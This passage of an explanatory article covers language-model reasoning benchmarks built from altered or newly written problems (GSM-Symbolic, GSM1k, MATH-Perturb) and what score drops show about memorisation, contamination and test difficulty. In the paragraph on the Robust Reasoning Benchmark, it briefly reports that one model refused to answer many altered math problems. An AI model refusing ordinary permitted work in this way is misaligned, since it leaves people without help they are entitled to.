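# Reasoning tests built from newly generated problems and unusual situations, and the drop in language-model scores they reveal

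## What a score drop on unfamiliar problems can mean

Developers compare large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, largely by their scores on published tests of mathematics, programming and logic. A high score may mean that a model can reason, but it may also mean that its training data contained the same questions or many like them, since the tests are on the internet and the training text is gathered there. Researchers check for this with problems that are unlikely to be in a model's training data. Some write new questions or generate them with a program. Others change the names, numbers or rules of familiar questions, or set a problem in an unusual situation. They then measure how far the score falls.

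Scores often fall on unfamiliar problems, but the drop is hard to interpret because several different faults, some in the model and some in the new test, can produce the same score.

### Training and testing

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes a piece of text and gives a probability for each word or word fragment that could come next. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous collection of text and adjust the parameters to make the actual next word more probable. In later stages, they may fine-tune the model by training it further on a chosen set of examples, such as several thousand arithmetic questions with worked solutions. They may also use reinforcement learning on checkable answers, in which the model tries problems, a program checks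 the results, and the parameters are adjusted to make the successful attempts more probable.

Developers mostly test the finished model on static benchmarks, which have a fixed, published set of questions. A dynamic benchmark generates its questions each time someone uses it. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021), a paper from OpenAI, introduced one of the best-known static benchmarks, GSM8K (Grade School Math 8K). The researchers paid people to write word problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and steered them away from questions that differ only in superficial details. The copy on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, has 7,473 questions for training and 1,319 for testing. In one question, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the solver has to find the total, which is 48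 + 24 = 72.

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) used a typical test setup in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They showed each model five worked examples from the training set, followed by a test question. A program then compared the last number in the reply with the official answer. This kind of marking ignores the working, so a solution that reaches the right answer through muddled reasoning counts as correct.

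The intermediate steps a model writes, called a chain of thought, still affect whether it gets the answer right. When Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a model with six billion parameters on GSM8K, it solved 20.6% of the test questions with written steps and 5.2% when it had to answer straight away. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model can do only a limited amount of computation to produce a single word, which may not be enough for a problem with many dependent steps. Writing down a partial result lets the model use it in later steps. Reasoning models rely on this more, because developers train them to write a long chain of thought before answering.

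In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues estimated, using what they called a naive extrapolation, that a model would need 10^16 parameters to reach 80% on GSM8K with plain fine-tuning. That was about 57,000 times as many as their largest model had. By the middle of 2024, the best models scored above 95%. Better models account for some of that rise, but it was unclear how much of the rest came from familiarity with the test.

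### How test questions get into the training data

GSM8K has been on the public web since 2021, so large collections of web text are likely to include copies of it. *Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task* (2024) lists reported cases of GSM8K contamination for the models Aquila2-34B, Llemma and Qwen-1.8B.

Developers try to filter test questions out of training data. The usual filters look for matching text, such as a run of 13 words that a training document shares with a test question, so they miss reworded copies. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, whose developers publish that data, for items that differ in wording from a test question but teach its solution. They found at least one for every question in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76%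 of the questions in a harder set from the programming-contest site CodeForces. The search probably missed others, because it covered all of the later-stage training data but only 1% of the pretraining text. The best single filter would have removed 6.5% of the items they found. Olmo's reinforcement-learning data also contained verbatim copies of about half of the test questions from ZebraLogic, a collection of logic puzzles. The Olmo team has since corrected this error.

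Contamination ordinarily means that test questions or close copies of them are in the training data. Li and Flanigan (2023), in *Task Contamination*, distinguish this from a milder condition, in which the training data contains other examples of the same task. In an example from Nwadike and colleagues, a model that has seen three GSM8K-style questions may well have to reason through a fourth. After 10,000, answering the next one can be closer to muscle memory, even though the model has never seen that question.

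Practice on this scale can be deliberate. *TinyGSM* (2023) describes a large set of machine-written problems in the style of GSM8K. Fine-tuning on them raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's score on the GSM8K test from 44.6% to 68.2%. More often, such practice is hard for outsiders to detect. The best evidence that it was widespread comes from *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024), which compared 56 models from before and after November 2023. For the same amount of pretraining computation, the newer models scored 19 points higher on GSM8K. When the researchers fine-tuned every model on the same 600,000 or so mathematics examples, that lead disappeared. They interpret this as a sign that the newer models had mainly had more practice at this kind of question.

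Another of the researchers' experiments suggests that the newer models had not simply stored more test questions. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, the newer models had no lead in the usual format, but one appeared when the researchers recast the same questions as multiple choice. A memory of particular questions should not depend so much on the format. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier and none is a reasoning model, so the 19-point figure applies only to that generation.

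Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues do not regard such practice as cheating, which seems reasonable, since schools prepare pupils for exams in the same way. But it changes what a score is evidence of. Researchers call test problems in-distribution when they come from the same source as the training problems, and out-of-distribution when they come from a different one. For a model fine-tuned on the 7,473 GSM8K training questions, the 1,319 test questions are new but in-distribution. A good score on them shows that the model can do GSM8K questions, but not how well it would do on other kinds of arithmetic problems. The distinction is less clear for models pretrained on much of the web, because that data includes almost every common kind of problem.

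### Measuring the gap

Suppose a model solves 95 out of 100 original questions. A researcher writes a variant of each, a changed version with its own correct answer, and the model solves 80 of those. The performance gap is 95 minus 80, or 15 percentage points. The relative fall is 15 divided by 95, or about 16%. A model that drops from 40 to 25 has the same 15-point gap, but its relative fall is 37.5%. An unexplained "15% drop" could mean either measure, so gaps are best given in percentage points.

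Chance also affects the size of the drop. If the two sets of 100 questions were independent samples, a measured gap of 15 points would be compatible with a true difference of about 6 to 24 points.

### Four explanations

The first possible explanation is recall, meaning that the model has stored a particular question with its answer or an outline of the solution, and fails when the question changes slightly. If the number of friends Natalia sells clips to in April is changed to 60, the correct total becomes 90, but a model working from memory may still give the original answer, 72. If recall is the cause, scores should drop even after trivial changes, but only on questions that were in the training data. A model trained before the test existed should show no drop. A model that has memorized a question should also assign unusually high probability to its original wording, since training raises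 the probability of the text it covers.

Zhang and colleagues looked for these signs by commissioning GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new questions that people wrote to match GSM8K. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new set, with the Phi and Mistral families showing some of the most consistent drops, while the leading models of the time lost almost nothing. Models that gave GSM8K's wording a higher probability tended to have larger gaps, but the rank correlation was a modest 0.36 (a figure the paper in places also labels r²). Llemma showed hardly any gap, although its training data contained a few GSM8K questions, and a Mistral model trained further on mathematics had one of the largest gaps without giving GSM8K's wording an especially high probability. Even Phi-2, which lost 6 points, solved more than half of the new questions. Recall seems to have played a real but partial role in 2024,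 and Zhang and colleagues doubt that it fully explains the gaps.

A model may instead have learned a routine that works only for the common forms of a problem. After training on thousands of questions that give one month's sales and ask for the total, it can answer such questions with any names and numbers. It may still fail when the question gives the total, 72, and asks for April's sales. If this explanation is right, changing only the names and numbers should lower scores little, and the drop should grow as the structure or rules differ more from those in the training problems. Training on one altered form should close the gap for that form but help less with other altered forms.

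Testing how far a good score carries over can therefore help distinguish recall from a narrow routine. In *ConStat*, Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024) propose three comparisons, each further from the original test: the same questions reworded, new questions of the same kind, and a different benchmark for the same skill. Failure on the reworded questions suggests that the model recalled the answers. A model that handles new questions of the same kind but does badly on the other benchmark more likely learned a narrow routine, although they warn that small, harmless differences between benchmarks can also change a score.

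Scores may also drop because the variants are harder. Larger numbers or an extra step will lower almost anyone's score. In that case, people should do worse on the variants too, as should models that cannot have seen the originals, and the gap should shrink once researchers match the two sets for difficulty. Chen, Pusarla and Ray (2025) raise the same problem in *DyCodeEval* for new programming tests, where a lower score may reflect a weaker model or a harder test. To address it, they change only the story around a programming problem and leave the algorithm alone. The same objection applies to GSM-Symbolic, a much-discussed test that puts new names and numbers into GSM8K questions.

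Zhang and colleagues tried to make their new questions as difficult as those in GSM8K. They discarded candidate questions until the sizes of the answers matched, and they gave both sets to 14 people who had not helped write them. In 15 minutes, these people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K questions and 4.36 new ones, so the new set was, if anything, slightly easier. Two older models whose training data predates GSM8K also did about equally well on both sets.

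When the two tests can't be matched in difficulty, other models' scores can provide a baseline. In an illustration by Dekoninck and colleagues, a suspect model scores 72% on the original test and 60% on a comparison test, a gap of 12 points. But judging by a set of reference models, a model that scores 60% on the comparison test should score only 37% on the original. The suspect model's original score is therefore 35 points higher than expected. The raw gap understates this excess because the comparison test is easier. If the comparison test is harder, the raw gap overstates the excess, and an uncontaminated model looks contaminated.

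Finally, some variants may be unclear or wrong. If a program changes Natalia's 48 friends to 47, the number of clips she sells in May becomes 23 and a half, which is impossible. Carefully written tests have such flaws too. One GSM8K question starts with ten stalls of cows but later divides new cows among twenty stalls. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that fewer than 2% of their questions had serious errors. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) put the figure at 5% in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, but they discarded 26 of the 300 questions they sampled, or almost 9%.

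If flawed questions cause a score drop, the errors should cluster on particular items, and removing those items should shrink the gap. Strong models should either disagree on these items or agree on an answer that differs from the official one. Vendrow and colleagues used this pattern to clean fifteen benchmarks, inspecting by hand every question that at least one of several leading models got wrong. On most of the benchmarks, more than half of the apparent failures came from flaws in the test. The rest were genuine model errors, and on most of the cleaned benchmarks no model available in January 2025 answered every question correctly.

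## Old test questions with new names and numbers

The easiest way to make unfamiliar questions is to change the details of a published test. A program can turn each old question into any number of variants that need the same steps. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple released the best-known test of this kind, *GSM-Symbolic*, in October 2024. They ran 25 models on altered GSM8K questions and concluded that language models imitate solutions from their training data and do not truly reason. Most of the models scored lower on the altered questions, but the strongest models' scores hardly fell, and models from 2025 and 2026 mostly lose only a few points.

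### Turning a question into a template

In one GSM8K question, Sophie has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings for her nephew. She then buys a tube of bouncy balls, which brings the total to 62 toys. The solver must find the number of balls in the tube, which is 62 − (31 + 8 + 9) = 14.

To make a template, the researchers replaced these details with variables. A program replaces Sophie's name with one from a list and can change the nephew to a cousin or a brother. Each of the three toy counts must be between 5 and 100, the total between 100 and 500, and the answer between 85 and 200. The three counts plus the answer must equal the total. For example, counts of 40, 25 and 35 with a total of 190 give an answer of 90. The program writes the chosen values into both the question and its worked solution.

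Other templates need divisibility conditions, such as an even number for Natalia's April sales, to keep the answers whole.

Several checks guard against mistakes. A program confirms that no original values remain in the template's text, that the original values meet the conditions, and that they lead to the original answer. The researchers also read ten random variants from each template. After running all the models, they rechecked any question that fewer than two models had answered correctly.

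These checks catch errors, but they don't ensure that the variants are as easy as the originals. In the Sophie template, the total is always at least 100 and the answer at least 85, so both are larger in every variant than in the original.

### New names, new numbers

Mirzadeh and colleagues made 100 templates from randomly chosen GSM8K test questions and generated 50 variants from each. This gave them 50 test sets, each containing one variant of every original question. Each prompt contained eight worked examples from GSM8K and asked for a step-by-step solution. The models always chose the most probable next word, so their answers did not vary at random. The exceptions were OpenAI's o1 models, which did not offer this setting.

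The table shows the accuracy of seven models in percent. Scores on the new questions are averages over the 50 sets. P1 and P2 are harder versions with one and two extra clauses, respectively.

| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | P1 | P2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 64.8 | 44.8 |
| Gemma2-9B | 87.0 | 79.1 | 68.1 | 41.8 |
| Llama3-8B | 74.0 | 74.6 | 53.8 | 28.3 |
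| GPT-4o-mini | 95.0 | 91.7 | 81.1 | 72.4 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 94.3 | 89.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 |

The first three are small models from Microsoft, Google and Meta, in the "instruct" versions that the companies fine-tuned to follow instructions. The paper also lists base versions without this fine-tuning, but several have exactly the same scores as the instruct versions, probably because of a copying error.

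Scores also varied from set to set. The gap between the best and worst sets was more than 12 points for Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini, although chance alone can produce a gap of roughly this size with sets of 100 questions.

The researchers report that every model scored lower on the new questions, but that result depends on the baseline. Their chart compares scores on the new questions with scores on the full GSM8K test, which puts Phi-3.5-mini's loss at 2.8 points. A fairer baseline is the 100 original questions used to make the templates. Against those, Phi-3.5-mini lost 5.9 points, and o1-mini and Llama3-8B made small gains instead of small losses.

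The researchers also tested six models with the names and the numbers changed separately. With only new names, five of the six did slightly better than on the originals. With only new numbers, four lost between 2.7 and 5.3 points and the other two lost nothing. With both changed, five of the six lost between 5.3 and 7.9 points.

A model that recalls the answer to a question would still be right after a name change, because the answer stays the same. The harmless name changes therefore don't rule out that the models were relying on memory. Only new numbers can expose this kind of recall, but they also change the arithmetic.

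Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that their variants have more three-digit answers than GSM8K, but doubt that this matters much. They found that 98.9% of the calculations in Gemma2-9B's solutions were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new questions. This small difference adds up over several calculations. If each question took four, Gemma2-9B would get all four right about 95.7% of the time on the originals and 93.4% on the variants, which could account for roughly 2 of the 8 points it lost. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) found a statistically significant change in only 8 of the 20 models they retested, and larger numbers explained half of those changes.

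### Extra clauses and the case for pattern matching

The drops were much larger when the researchers made the questions longer. In one template, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so a 60-minute call costs $31. An easier version, M1, leaves out the price change, so the call costs $36. P1 adds a second price cut, to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, and the call costs $24. P2 keeps both cuts and adds a 25% discount on bills over $10, which lowers the cost to $18.

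Phi-3.5-mini scored 87.6% on M1 but only 44.8% on P2. Mirzadeh and colleagues argue that the amount of reasoning grows steadily from version to version while accuracy falls faster and faster. They would expect this from a system that looks for similar solutions in its training data, since close matches become rarer as questions get longer. They also cite the models' trouble with irrelevant details and an experiment in which fine-tuning on P1 did not improve scores on P2.

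The results on P1 and P2 are weak evidence for this claim. These questions are harder, so people would probably do worse on them too, and the researchers report no human scores for comparison. They also note that an extra clause doesn't always add exactly one step, so it's hard to say how fast accuracy should fall. The best models also don't fit the claim. GPT-4o lost 7 points between the ordinary variants and P2, and o1-preview did slightly better on P2. If all language models had this fault, o1-preview should have shown it too.

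### The same questions on later models

In *MathRobust-LV*, Kirtane, Khanna and Relan (2025) tested 21 newer open models, whose parameters anyone can download, on the GSM-Symbolic questions. Nineteen scored 0.2 to 6.7 points lower than they did on GSM8K. The comparison again uses the full GSM8K test, so part of each gap may come from the choice of the 100 questions.

On P2, the newer models did far better than those of 2024. Qwen3-14B scored 93.9% on the ordinary variants and 89.4% on P2. Two versions of Microsoft's Phi-4-mini show how much the long chain of thought matters. The standard version's score fell from 86.5% on the ordinary variants to 63.5% on P2, while the reasoning version, which is the same size, dropped only from 91.5% to 85.3%. The larger Phi-4-reasoning's score did not fall. Much of the 2024 drop therefore seems to have come from how models used their written steps, or from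 too little training on longer problems, both of which developers could fix.

The largest model in this comparison has fewer than 15 billion parameters. Kutakh (2026) tested a commercial model in *Reasoning, Code, or Both?*, giving 1,000 of the altered questions and their originals to Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller and cheaper models. It got 97.9% of the originals and 96.6% of the altered questions right.

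Kutakh also counted how individual answers changed, since an average can hide these changes. In 18 of the 1,000 pairs, the model solved the original and failed the variant. In 5 it did the reverse, and in 977 the result was the same for both questions. Having the model write a Python program for the calculation did not help. It then solved the original and failed the variant in 31 pairs, although the difference between the methods was not statistically significant.

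Many of these failures came from a single template, in which Allan buys 60 cannoli and "40 fewer corns than the number of cannolis". It isn't clear whether the number of cannoli includes only those he bought or all those he now has. The model solved the original almost every time, but it failed 9 of the 11 variants when it wrote programs and 2 when it used ordinary written steps. If models happen to read a flawed question as intended, their errors after its numbers change can look like failures of reasoning.

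Apple published the templates and the 5,000 generated questions, so models from 2025 and 2026 may have trained on them. Putting new numbers into the same templates would create questions the models haven't seen, but the models may still have trained on questions of the same kind.

### New questions written by people

A template produces only questions with the same structure as the original. A model that has learned the outline of each GSM8K solution could therefore do well on GSM-Symbolic without being able to solve much else. GSM1k, the set of new questions that Zhang and colleagues commissioned, is a stricter test in this respect because its writers made up new situations.

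Each writer saw three GSM8K questions of about the same length and wrote a new one that needed a set number of steps, without help from language models. In one new question, Lee buys six shares at $40 each, wants to make $24, and has to work out the selling price per share, which is $44. A second person then solved each question without seeing the answer, and the team discarded the question if the two answers differed. Of the 2,108 questions, 1,419 passed this check. The team removed another 214 after further checks and to keep the answers similar in size to GSM8K's.

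The new questions look much like the old ones. When 19 people tried to pick out a GSM1k question mixed in with four from GSM8K, they succeeded 21.8% of the time, about the same as the 20% expected from guessing.

The largest drop is 8% in the version of the paper that Zhang and colleagues published at the NeurIPS conference, and this is the figure to use. It was 13% in their first version, which they posted in May 2024 and revised that November. Tom's Guide reported the 13% figure at the time in *AI models are getting better at grade school math*, and it still appears in the summary on the website of Scale AI, the company behind the study.

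The leading models of 2024 showed little or no drop in score on GSM1k, as did GPT-4o on GSM-Symbolic. Their developers may have been more careful to keep test questions out of the training data, or the models may have learned to solve such problems whether or not they had seen the test. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation because only the largest model in the Mistral family showed no drop. It seems unlikely that the company filtered the data for that model alone.

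The team kept GSM1k private but promised to publish it by June 2025, so newer models may have been trained on its questions too.

### Competition problems as programs

*Functional Benchmarks for Robust Evaluation of Reasoning Performance, and the Reasoning Gap* (Srivastava et al., 2024) reported much larger drops eight months before GSM-Symbolic. Srivastava and colleagues took 2,060 of the 5,000 test problems in MATH, a benchmark drawn from American high-school competitions, and rewrote them as short programs. They chose the problems that at least one of their models could already solve.

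One problem asks for the probability that the two Es in SIXTEEN are not next to each other when someone shuffles the letters. The answer is 5/7. For any n-letter word with exactly two Es, it is (n − 2)/n, so the program makes up a string of 6 to 16 letters with two Es and calculates the answer from its length. An 11-letter string gives 9/11. The researchers used this method to generate three complete sets of new problems, which they call snapshots. GPT-4 solved the original SIXTEEN problem but only one of its three new versions.

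GPT-4 solved 25.98% of the original MATH problems, but only 10.82% in the original and all three new versions, a relative fall of 58%. For other models the fall was as high as 80%. People usually quote these relative figures, but in percentage points GPT-4's gap was about 15. GPT-4 had solved 1,060 of the original problems that the researchers were able to vary, and it solved only 302 of those in every version.

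Part of this gap comes from how the researchers measured it. A model got credit only if it solved both the original problem and the new versions, so it got none for a problem it failed in the original and solved in the new versions. In Kutakh's terms, the gap includes the pairs that broke but not the pairs that the change fixed. It can therefore never be negative, and any inconsistency makes it larger. Requiring three new versions instead of one made less difference, since the gap was already close to its final size with one.

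A more serious problem is that Srivastava and colleagues did not ask the models for a chain of thought. Without written steps, a model can work out few competition problems, so a larger share of its correct answers will come from memory or luck, and changing the numbers removes those answers. The researchers themselves expected the gap to shrink with better prompts.

Some of the new problems were also harder or faulty. In one original problem, the solver must find the probability that spinning two spinners with small numbers on them gives an even two-digit product. The published program that generates new versions of this problem can choose five-digit numbers. It can also add up to five extra numbers to the first spinner, while the text still describes it as having four sections. GPT-4 answered "no solution" to all three new versions. The researchers took this as a sign that its original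 answer had not come from real reasoning, but it seems reasonable to give up on such a problem when solving it without writing out the steps.

### Changes that break the method

The original method still works in all of these template tests, so they are good at detecting stored answers but poor at detecting a model that applies a familiar method without checking whether it fits. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) therefore includes two variants of each of 279 problems from the hardest level of MATH. The original method solves the first variant but not the second, even though the second looks almost the same as the original problem. Twelve PhD students made the changes, keeping them as small as possible and making sure both variants had new answers.

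The models wrote out their reasoning this time. The table gives their accuracy in percent.

| Model | Original | Original method still works | Original method fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| o1-preview | 87.8 | 87.8 | 72.4 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.6 | 31.5 | 10.0 |
| MetaMath-13B | 21.1 | 7.5 | 5.7 |

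When the original method still worked, most models lost 6 points or less, and the two o1 models lost nothing. Huang and colleagues contrast these results with the 58% to 80% drops on the functional version of MATH and see them as a sign of progress. Newer models are probably part of the reason, but chain of thought and simpler scoring must have helped too.

The scores of MetaMath-13B, a small model specialised in mathematics, show the pattern expected from recall. Of the 279 problems, 164 came from the part of MATH that developers use for training. On these, its score fell from 32.3% to 7.3% after simple changes. On the 115 problems from the test part, it rose from 5.2% to 7.8%. The model therefore did better only on problems it had probably trained on, and simple changes removed that advantage. Most of the other models also lost accuracy mainly on the training problems, but their drop was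 much smaller.

All the models did worse on variants that the original method could not solve, and o1-mini lost 16 points. The drop alone is not very informative, since these variants are harder by design, so the researchers read the solutions to find out what had gone wrong. One original problem seats ten people at a round table, picks three at random and asks for the probability that they are sitting in a row, which is 1/12. In the variant, the three present in a fixed order, and each must sit next to the person who presents immediately before or after them. The second presenter must therefore sit in the middle, which makes the answer 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes noted the new condition, reduced it to "all three sit in a row" and answered 1/12.

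Huang and colleagues attributed about 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to mistakes of this kind. These are rough estimates, since they examined only 20 errors from each model. Still, the models' solutions are better evidence than their scores that they rely on a narrow routine, because difficulty alone would not make a model especially likely to reuse the old method.

Another experiment supports this reading. The researchers put the original problem and its solution in the prompt as an example. Nearly all the models then did better on the variants that could be solved by the same method. On the variants that needed a different method, the example helped with some problems but misled the models on others, and most models gained less than 5 points overall. The larger models were misled more often than the smaller ones, perhaps because they are better at following an example.

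### Rewording competition problems

More recent models' scores have stayed fairly steady when only the wording of a competition problem changes. For the main part of their study, Kirtane and colleagues used 130 problems, half from MATH and half from other competitions. They had language models write four new versions of each problem, changing dog walkers to book collectors, for example, and checked the versions by hand. The numbers and answers stayed the same, so harder arithmetic can't explain any drop in scores.

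GPT-5 went from 97.7% on the original problems to 96.9% on the reworded ones, and Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 96.1% to 96.4%. With 130 original problems, a change of less than one point is about one problem. Claude Opus lost about 3 points, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model from Nvidia lost 11.5. Small models still seem to depend more on familiar wording, though a few of the weakest scored higher on the reworded problems.

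*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) makes more drastic changes, applying 13 kinds of alteration to problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a difficult American math competition. All the models did relatively well with substitutions that affect the meaning of words, but open models did badly when the text itself was distorted. Two of the open models, Nemotron-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, had average drops of 53% and 47%. Most of the closed models held up well. Claude Opus 4.6 had an average drop of 52%, mostly because it refused to answer many of the altered problems.

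## Statistical re-analyses of the new-numbers results

GSM-Symbolic has 5,000 altered questions but only 100 originals to compare them with, so each reported gap between original and altered scores depends heavily on how a model happened to do on those 100. Two later studies tested whether the gaps are larger than chance would produce, and whether larger numbers in the altered questions could have caused them. For most individual models, the gap is too uncertain to support a firm conclusion. Still, nearly all the open models scored somewhat lower on the altered questions, and larger numbers seem to explain only part of this.

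### How uncertain a score on 100 questions is

In *Towards More Rigorous Evaluations of Language Models*, a post on the blog of the machine-learning conference ICLR, Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) re-examined the published scores. They treat each answer as a coin flip with a fixed probability p of being correct. The number of correct answers to n questions then has variance np(1 − p), so a model with a true accuracy of 85% would usually score between 78% and 92% on a set of 100 questions.

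To get from a score back to a plausible range for the true accuracy, they use the Wilson interval:

(s + z²/2n ± z√(s(1 − s)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here s is the score, n is the number of questions, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Phi-3.5-mini got 88 of the 100 original questions right, which gives an interval of 80.2% to 93.0%. Its average on the altered questions, 82.1%, is inside that interval, so its score on the originals may have been high by chance.

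Many papers use a simpler formula for a score s on n questions, s ± 1.96√(s(1 − s)/n), which tends to understate the uncertainty. For a model that gets every question right, it gives a range of zero width. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with 100 questions and found that the formula's 95% ranges contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one.

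The coin-flip model also accounts for the 15-point gap between Phi-3.5-mini's best and worst sets of altered questions. Under this model, an accuracy of 82.1% would typically produce a gap of about 17 points. The variance, p(1 − p), grows as accuracy p falls towards 50%, so scores should spread out more on the harder versions of the test, P1 and P2, however the language models solve the questions.

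However, the Wilson interval overstates the uncertainty in this comparison. It treats the 100 originals as a fresh sample, but the altered questions come from the same 100 templates, so an unusually easy or hard choice of templates affects both scores. A better test treats the originals as a 51st set and compares their score with the spread of scores on the 50 altered sets. Phi-3.5-mini's original score is 1.7 standard deviations above its average on the altered sets, which is within the normal range of chance. Gemma2-9B's is 2.6 standard deviations above, which chance would rarely produce. But when Długosz and colleagues ran Gemma2-9B again, its drop shrank from 7.9 points to 3.4 and was not statistically significant.

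### Testing models separately and together

Ivanova and colleagues compared each model's two scores with Fisher's exact test, a standard test for a difference between two success rates. At the usual 5% level, only four of the 25 models showed a significant difference. Gemma-7b, Phi-2 and Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.1 did worse on the altered questions, and Llama3-8b did better.

Two of these four results, for the base models Gemma-7b and Llama3-8b, probably come from the apparent copying error in the original paper's scores. In the rerun by Długosz and colleagues, Gemma-7b scored 48.0% on the original problems and 47.7% on the variants, a drop of 0.3 points rather than 24. Llama3-8b fell from 55.0% to 47.4%, whereas the original paper reported a rise from 61.0% to 74.6%.

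A drop can be real even if it isn't statistically significant. If a model gets about 85% of the originals right, the true drop has to be about 10 points for a test like this to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Most of the reported drops are smaller. Every model had a significant loss on questions with irrelevant details, where the drops were much larger.

Analyzing several models together can reveal a small drop that they share. Ivanova and colleagues used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the score differences by size and checks whether the losses outweigh the gains. They picked one model from each of seven families because related models tend to succeed and fail together. With the largest model from each family, the two-sided p-value was 0.047, meaning that chance alone would produce a result at least this lopsided about 5% of the time. With the smallest models, it was 0.078.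 The researchers call this weak evidence of a decline.

Even this test can't show why the scores fell. All the models answered the same questions, so if the variants are slightly harder, every model's score should drop a little.

### Why 50 variants are not 50 separate questions

If a model doesn't know how to handle a discount, it may fail all 50 variants of a discount question, and those 50 failures provide little more evidence than one would. In the rerun by Długosz and colleagues, the largest model, Gemma2-27B, got the original question and all its variants either all right or all wrong on 56 of the 100 templates.

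Treating related test questions as independent makes results look more precise than they are. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example from MGSM, a test of 250 math questions, each presented in several languages. The standard error was 0.86 points when all 2,500 questions were treated as independent, but 1.62 points after accounting for the links between translations. A similar adjustment tripled the standard error on a reading test with many questions about each passage.

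Długosz and colleagues handled the problem with a mixed model, a kind of regression that gives each template its own level of difficulty:

log(odds of a correct answer) = a + bV + u

The odds are the probability of a right answer divided by the probability of a wrong one. V is 0 for an original question and 1 for a variant, and u is a random effect for how much easier or harder a template is than average. The coefficient b measures how much the odds change between an original and its variants. The model assumes this change is the same for every template, which is a simplification.

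The re-analysis tested 20 open models on the 100 original problems and all 5,000 variants, using the same eight worked examples as the original study. Eight models' scores changed significantly, and all eight fell. An earlier version of the paper reported ten significant changes, but the revised version replaces a quick approximation with a more reliable method that refits the regression up to 2,000 times.

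With 20 tests at the 5% level, about one should be significant by chance. After a correction for this, only Phi-2's drop remained significant. It was also by far the largest, from 60.0% to 39.7%.

Yet 19 of the 20 models scored lower on the variants, and the average drop was 5.3 points. The models are related and were tested on variants of the same 100 originals, so this is much weaker evidence than 19 drops in 20 independent trials. The results still look more like a small, noisy general decline than no decline.

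### Larger numbers

Ivanova and colleagues point out that the toy-counting template can't reproduce the original question, because the original total of 62 is outside the template's range of 100 to 500. They suggest ranges closer to the original, such as 10 to 100 for the total and 4 to 40 for the bouncy balls.

To estimate how much this matters, they gave two models simple additions and measured how accuracy changed with the number of digits and carries. They then calculated each model's chance of getting all three sums in the toy question right. With the template's ranges, Phi-3.5-mini's chances on the three sums were 94.9%, 94.1% and 92.0%. These multiply to about 82.1%, which happens to equal its average score on GSM-Symbolic. With the smaller numbers, the chance rose to 86.6%. The 4.5-point difference is close to the model's actual drop of 5.9 points. For Llama3-8B, the difference was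 only 0.8 points.

The estimate for Phi-3.5-mini is probably too pessimistic. It implies that, even with the smaller numbers, arithmetic errors alone would limit the model to 86.6% on this question. But the model solved 88% of the originals, many of which need several calculations and allow other kinds of mistakes. The estimate also covers only one template, and others may have number ranges closer to the original values.

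Mirzadeh and colleagues reply that models calculate very accurately in this range. They tested Gemma2-9B and Phi-3-medium with at least 1,000 sums for each operation and number of digits, and found nearly perfect addition up to four digits. But Shrestha, Kim and Ross (2025) found in *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* that models calculate much less accurately when the same sums are part of a word problem. They also found that larger numbers led to more logical errors, even though the steps stayed the same.

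The calculations that models write in their solutions are therefore better evidence. Gemma2-9B got 99.3% of its three-digit calculations right on GSM8K and 97.6% on the altered questions. The difference across all its calculations was smaller, and could explain perhaps a quarter of the model's drop in score.

Arithmetic errors explain even less of the drop on P2, the version with two extra clauses. Gemma2-9B still got 97.1% of its calculations right on P2, but its score fell from 79.1% to 41.8%. Arithmetic errors alone would cause a fall that large only if each question needed about 20 extra calculations. More likely, the model often set up these longer problems incorrectly.

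Długosz and colleagues compared the size of the numbers in the originals and variants across all the questions. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, was 0.12, so for some cutoff, the share of numbers above it is 12 percentage points higher in the variants. Mirzadeh and colleagues had written that the range of numbers did not increase significantly.

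The re-analysis then added number size to the mixed model. Each question's score was the sum of the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in its text. The original toy question, with 31, 8, 9 and 62, scores 5.1, while a variant with 40, 25, 35 and 190 scores 6.8. For Phi-3.5-mini, each extra point lowered the odds of a correct answer by about a quarter.

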